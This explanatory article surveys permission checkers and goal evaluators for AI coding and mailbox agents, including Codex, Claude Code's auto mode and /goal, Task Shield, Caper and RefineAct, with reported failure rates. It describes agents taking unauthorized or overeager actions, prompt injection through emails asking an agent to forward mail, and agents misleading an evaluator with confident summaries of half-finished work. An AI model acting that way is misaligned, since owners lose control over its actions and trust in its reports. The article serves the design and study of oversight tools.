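Codex's checker rates how well the user has authorized each action and how much damage the action could do. When the limits were stated, it gave 76 of the 84 unauthorized actions a low authorization rating. Of these 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In nearly all of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible.

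A human assistant might reason the same way, and most people would welcome that for trivial matters. But if the mailbox owner has said "never move a client's message without approval", being able to move the message back later doesn't justify moving it. A system that combines the two ratings needs a rule for when a missing permission blocks an action regardless of the other rating.

*Ajar* (2026), a test of several permission systems, found the opposite case, in which Claude Code's auto mode allowed every call the test presented when the instruction came from the user's own message. This fits the design, which guards against the agent's choices more than the user's. But Anthropic's August announcement describes a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier should never approve even when the user asks.

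### When the text of the action isn't enough

A checker makes some mistakes because it lacks facts about an action's target. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier list that the checker never receives. Yang and colleagues tested this with a common procedure that could run on any model. When the limits were stated, the procedure missed 60% of the unauthorized job cancellations if it wasn't given the earlier results and 4% if it was.

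This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that tool results made its classifier worse. But Anthropic added the agent's messages at the same time, and Yang and colleagues also found no overall benefit from tool results when the checker was given the original requests. A tool result may show that a job belongs to Maria, but that helps only if the checker also knows that the agent may cancel only Alex's jobs.

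Even a complete command may not show what will happen. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", a standard command that runs whatever instructions the project has stored under that name. In response to the same user request, it deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy without network access and records which files the command changed, which sensitive files it read and whether it tried to connect to anything. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

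Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks with hidden damage, each paired with a harmless version that had the same request and command. Inside Claude Code, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with the built-in check and in 6.9% with Caper. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the rates were closer, at 14.8% and 10.0%. Both checks used an OpenAI model and the agent used a Chinese one, so these figures don't measure Claude Code as Anthropic sells it.

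Observing a command's effects mattered more than reasoning harder about them. When the same model had to predict the effects from the files the command used, it prevented the harm about as well but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, compared with 1.0% when it was given the observed effects.

Trial runs work well for changes to files, which the system can undo. They are less useful for an agent that sends email, because nobody can take back a sent message. The mailbox agent could test its archiving on a copy of the inbox, but the owner would still need another way to check what it sends.

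### Task Shield and the test of relevance

An older approach asks only whether an action serves the user's task. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, designed it for attacks in which a web page or email contains instructions for the agent. The system works in three steps:

1. A language model extracts every instruction from each new message. Those from the user go on a list of tasks.
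2. For each instruction from another source, including the agent's own plans and tool calls, the model estimates how much it contributes to each task on the list, from 0 to 1, and the system adds up the scores.
3. If the total is 0, the system treats the instruction as misaligned. It stops a misaligned tool call and reminds the agent what the user asked for.

The system rejects an instruction e if Σ c(e, t) = 0, where the sum is over the user's tasks t and c(e, t) is the estimated contribution of e to t.

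Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Without protection, the most effective attack succeeded in 47.69% of cases. Task Shield reduced this to 2.07%. The agent also completed 69.79% of its users' tasks during the attack, up from 50.08%, presumably because it was no longer carrying out the attacker's tasks. GPT-4o is now outdated, and the researchers ran each task only once, but the reduction is far too large to be due to chance.

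The relevance test works well here because the attacker's instructions usually have nothing to do with the user's task. If an email contains instructions to forward everything to a stranger, following them would contribute nothing to the mailbox agent's task of archiving old messages, so the total is 0.

This check gives little protection against overeager actions. Archiving a client's old thread without approval and permanently deleting 3,000 newsletters both contribute to a tidy inbox, so both get positive scores and pass. Jia and colleagues set the passing threshold at zero so that the agent could take intermediate steps that help only a little. Raising it would not solve the problem, because an overeager action may contribute a great deal.

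*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separately checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the action fits the user's goal, and whether the action's details match what the user specified. The last check would catch an agent that sends the right report to the wrong person, which a test of relevance might accept. Attacks succeeded in 0.65% of cases, and the agent's success at its own tasks fell by 1.45% on average. The method is closer to a test of authorization, but it still depends on the user having specified the details.

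### RefineAct and rules derived from the request

*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) turns the request into logical rules before the agent starts and checks every action against them. The paper's example request is "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000."

First, a language model writes the goal in Prolog, a programming language based on logic:

`user_goal(transfer_money, [param(recipient, alice), param(amount, 500), param(threshold, 1000)], [balance_check]).`

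A second model call turns this into a plan. Each step has a *precondition*, which must be true before the step, and a *postcondition*, which should be true afterwards. It can also have a constraint that requires the user's confirmation:

| Step | Precondition | Postcondition | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the balance | None | The balance is known | None |
| Transfer $500 to Alice | The balance is known | The transfer is complete | The user confirms the details |

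The model also lists pieces of text that make an action risky. Some, such as a command to delete an entire disk, get the action rejected outright, and others require the user's consent.

As the agent works, a Prolog program checks each action. If the agent tries to transfer the money first, the program detects that the balance isn't known yet and prompts the agent to check it. The program can approve an action, approve it after confirmation, send it back for revision, or reject it. It also checks the agent's final answer, and the agent can't declare the task finished unless the last step's postcondition is on record.

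The example also shows how a plan can omit a user's condition. The user wanted the transfer only if the balance exceeded $1,000. The plan requires the agent to know the balance, but no step compares it with $1,000. If the balance were $800, the transfer would satisfy every precondition, and only the user's confirmation could stop it. Batole and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the program enforces the written specification even when it differs from what the user wanted.

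RefineAct reduced the share of tasks with a safety failure from 77% to 39% in a test on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools so that mistakes do no real harm. The average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3, probably because the program kept agents from skipping steps or stopping early. The checks added about 20 seconds to an average task of 34 seconds.

The program made 1,081 decisions:

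| Verdict | Share of actions |
|---|---|
| Approved | 50.7% |
| Sent back for revision | 27.0% |
| Approved after confirmation | 21.4% |
| Rejected | 0.9% |

When asked for a revision, the agent produced an acceptable action in 68% of cases. The rate was 95% for software development but 51% for household devices, where the program identified the missing condition but the agent often couldn't satisfy it.

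The remaining 39% is a high failure rate for a system that enforces rules. One reason may be that after three failed attempts at revision, the agent can go ahead with its last proposed action, unless that action is the final answer. For an agent that deletes or sends things, it would be safer to stop and ask. The paper also says in one place that the agent ran on o1 and in another that it ran on GPT-4o-mini. If the protected agent had the stronger model, some of the improvement came from the model and not from the rules.

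RefineAct's rules give the same answer every time, and the owner can inspect them. They can also record that one step must come before another, which Task Shield's scores don't. But the model has to identify the relevant limits before the work starts, while Claude Code's classifier can evaluate an action that nobody anticipated.

### Deciding that the goal is met

RefineAct's final check relies on postconditions that the program records when it approves the matching steps. A postcondition such as "the transfer is complete" is therefore the plan's prediction, and it would be wrong if the bank accepted the command but held the payment. All tests of completion face this difficulty, so a good one needs evidence of the actual result.

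Claude Code and Codex both have a /goal command that keeps the agent working until a condition is met. They differ in what judges whether the condition is met and what that judge can examine.

In Claude Code, a separate, smaller model decides whether the goal's condition has been met. According to Anthropic's documentation, this evaluator receives the condition and the conversation so far each time the agent finishes a turn, then returns a verdict with a short reason. If the condition isn't met yet, the agent continues and uses the reason as guidance. If it is met, or if the evaluator judges it impossible, the goal ends.

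The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it relies on what the agent has put in the conversation. "All tests in the login folder pass" works as a condition because the agent runs the tests and the results appear in the conversation. If the condition were "The program is secure", the evaluator would have little to judge besides the agent's opinion. Anthropic advises users to name one measurable end state, how the agent should prove it, and anything that must not change in the process.

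The permission classifier doesn't read the agent's own messages, because they might lead it to make a bad decision. The /goal evaluator does read them, so a confident summary of half-finished work could mislead it, particularly if the condition doesn't require any specific output.

In Codex, the working model itself decides whether the task is finished. According to OpenAI's guide, it must first compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as files, test results, logs or measurements. It has better access to the evidence than Claude Code's evaluator, since it can open a file or repeat a test. But it is judging its own work, and if it misunderstood the request at the start, it will probably misunderstand it in the same way at the end. Neither company's guide gives an error rate for its check.

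OpenAI recommends that a goal for Codex cover six things: the outcome, the evidence that will prove it, what must not get worse, what the agent may use, how it should choose its next attempt, and when it should give up. The goal "improve performance" gives Codex nothing to test. A better goal is to bring the checkout's response time below 120 milliseconds on a particular benchmark while keeping all the correctness tests passing. Reducing the time from 180 to 135 milliseconds doesn't meet this goal, and neither does running out of budget.

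#### A met condition and the intended result

Even a perfect evaluator establishes only that the written condition is true. Suppose the mailbox owner sets the goal "no message in the inbox is older than 30 days". The agent could meet it by archiving the newsletters and asking about the clients' threads, by archiving everything, or by deleting everything. The condition therefore isn't sufficient for what the owner wants. It isn't necessary either if the owner would rather keep an old client thread in the inbox than have it archived without approval.

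The same gap exists in technical goals. The checkout could respond within 120 milliseconds on the benchmark and still be slow for real customers, whose orders differ from the test orders. More measurements narrow the gap, but the owner has to think of them.

Checking the end state also doesn't show how the agent got there. If the request includes "Ask me before moving a client's message", the final inbox looks the same whether or not the agent asked first, so the evaluator needs the log of actions and approvals. In a long session, compaction may have replaced the early part of that log with a summary.

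Checks on single actions can cover some of this because they catch an unauthorized action when it happens. But they miss what the agent fails to do, and an agent can gradually drift towards a different goal through 200 harmless actions that each pass. The two kinds of check therefore complement each other. Anthropic presents auto mode and /goal as a pair because auto mode removes the requests for permission within a turn and /goal removes the need to prompt the agent between turns. An owner who uses both may not look at the work until it is finished.

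The final report then becomes the owner's main chance to notice a mistake. OpenAI's guide gives a useful example from an attempt to reproduce a finance paper. The goal required a report that separated confirmed results, approximate results, and results the agent could not reproduce. The mailbox owner could ask for a list of every client message the agent moved, the approval for each, and the messages it wasn't sure about. This list would show that a contract had been archived, which a report saying only "inbox tidy, goal met" would leave out.
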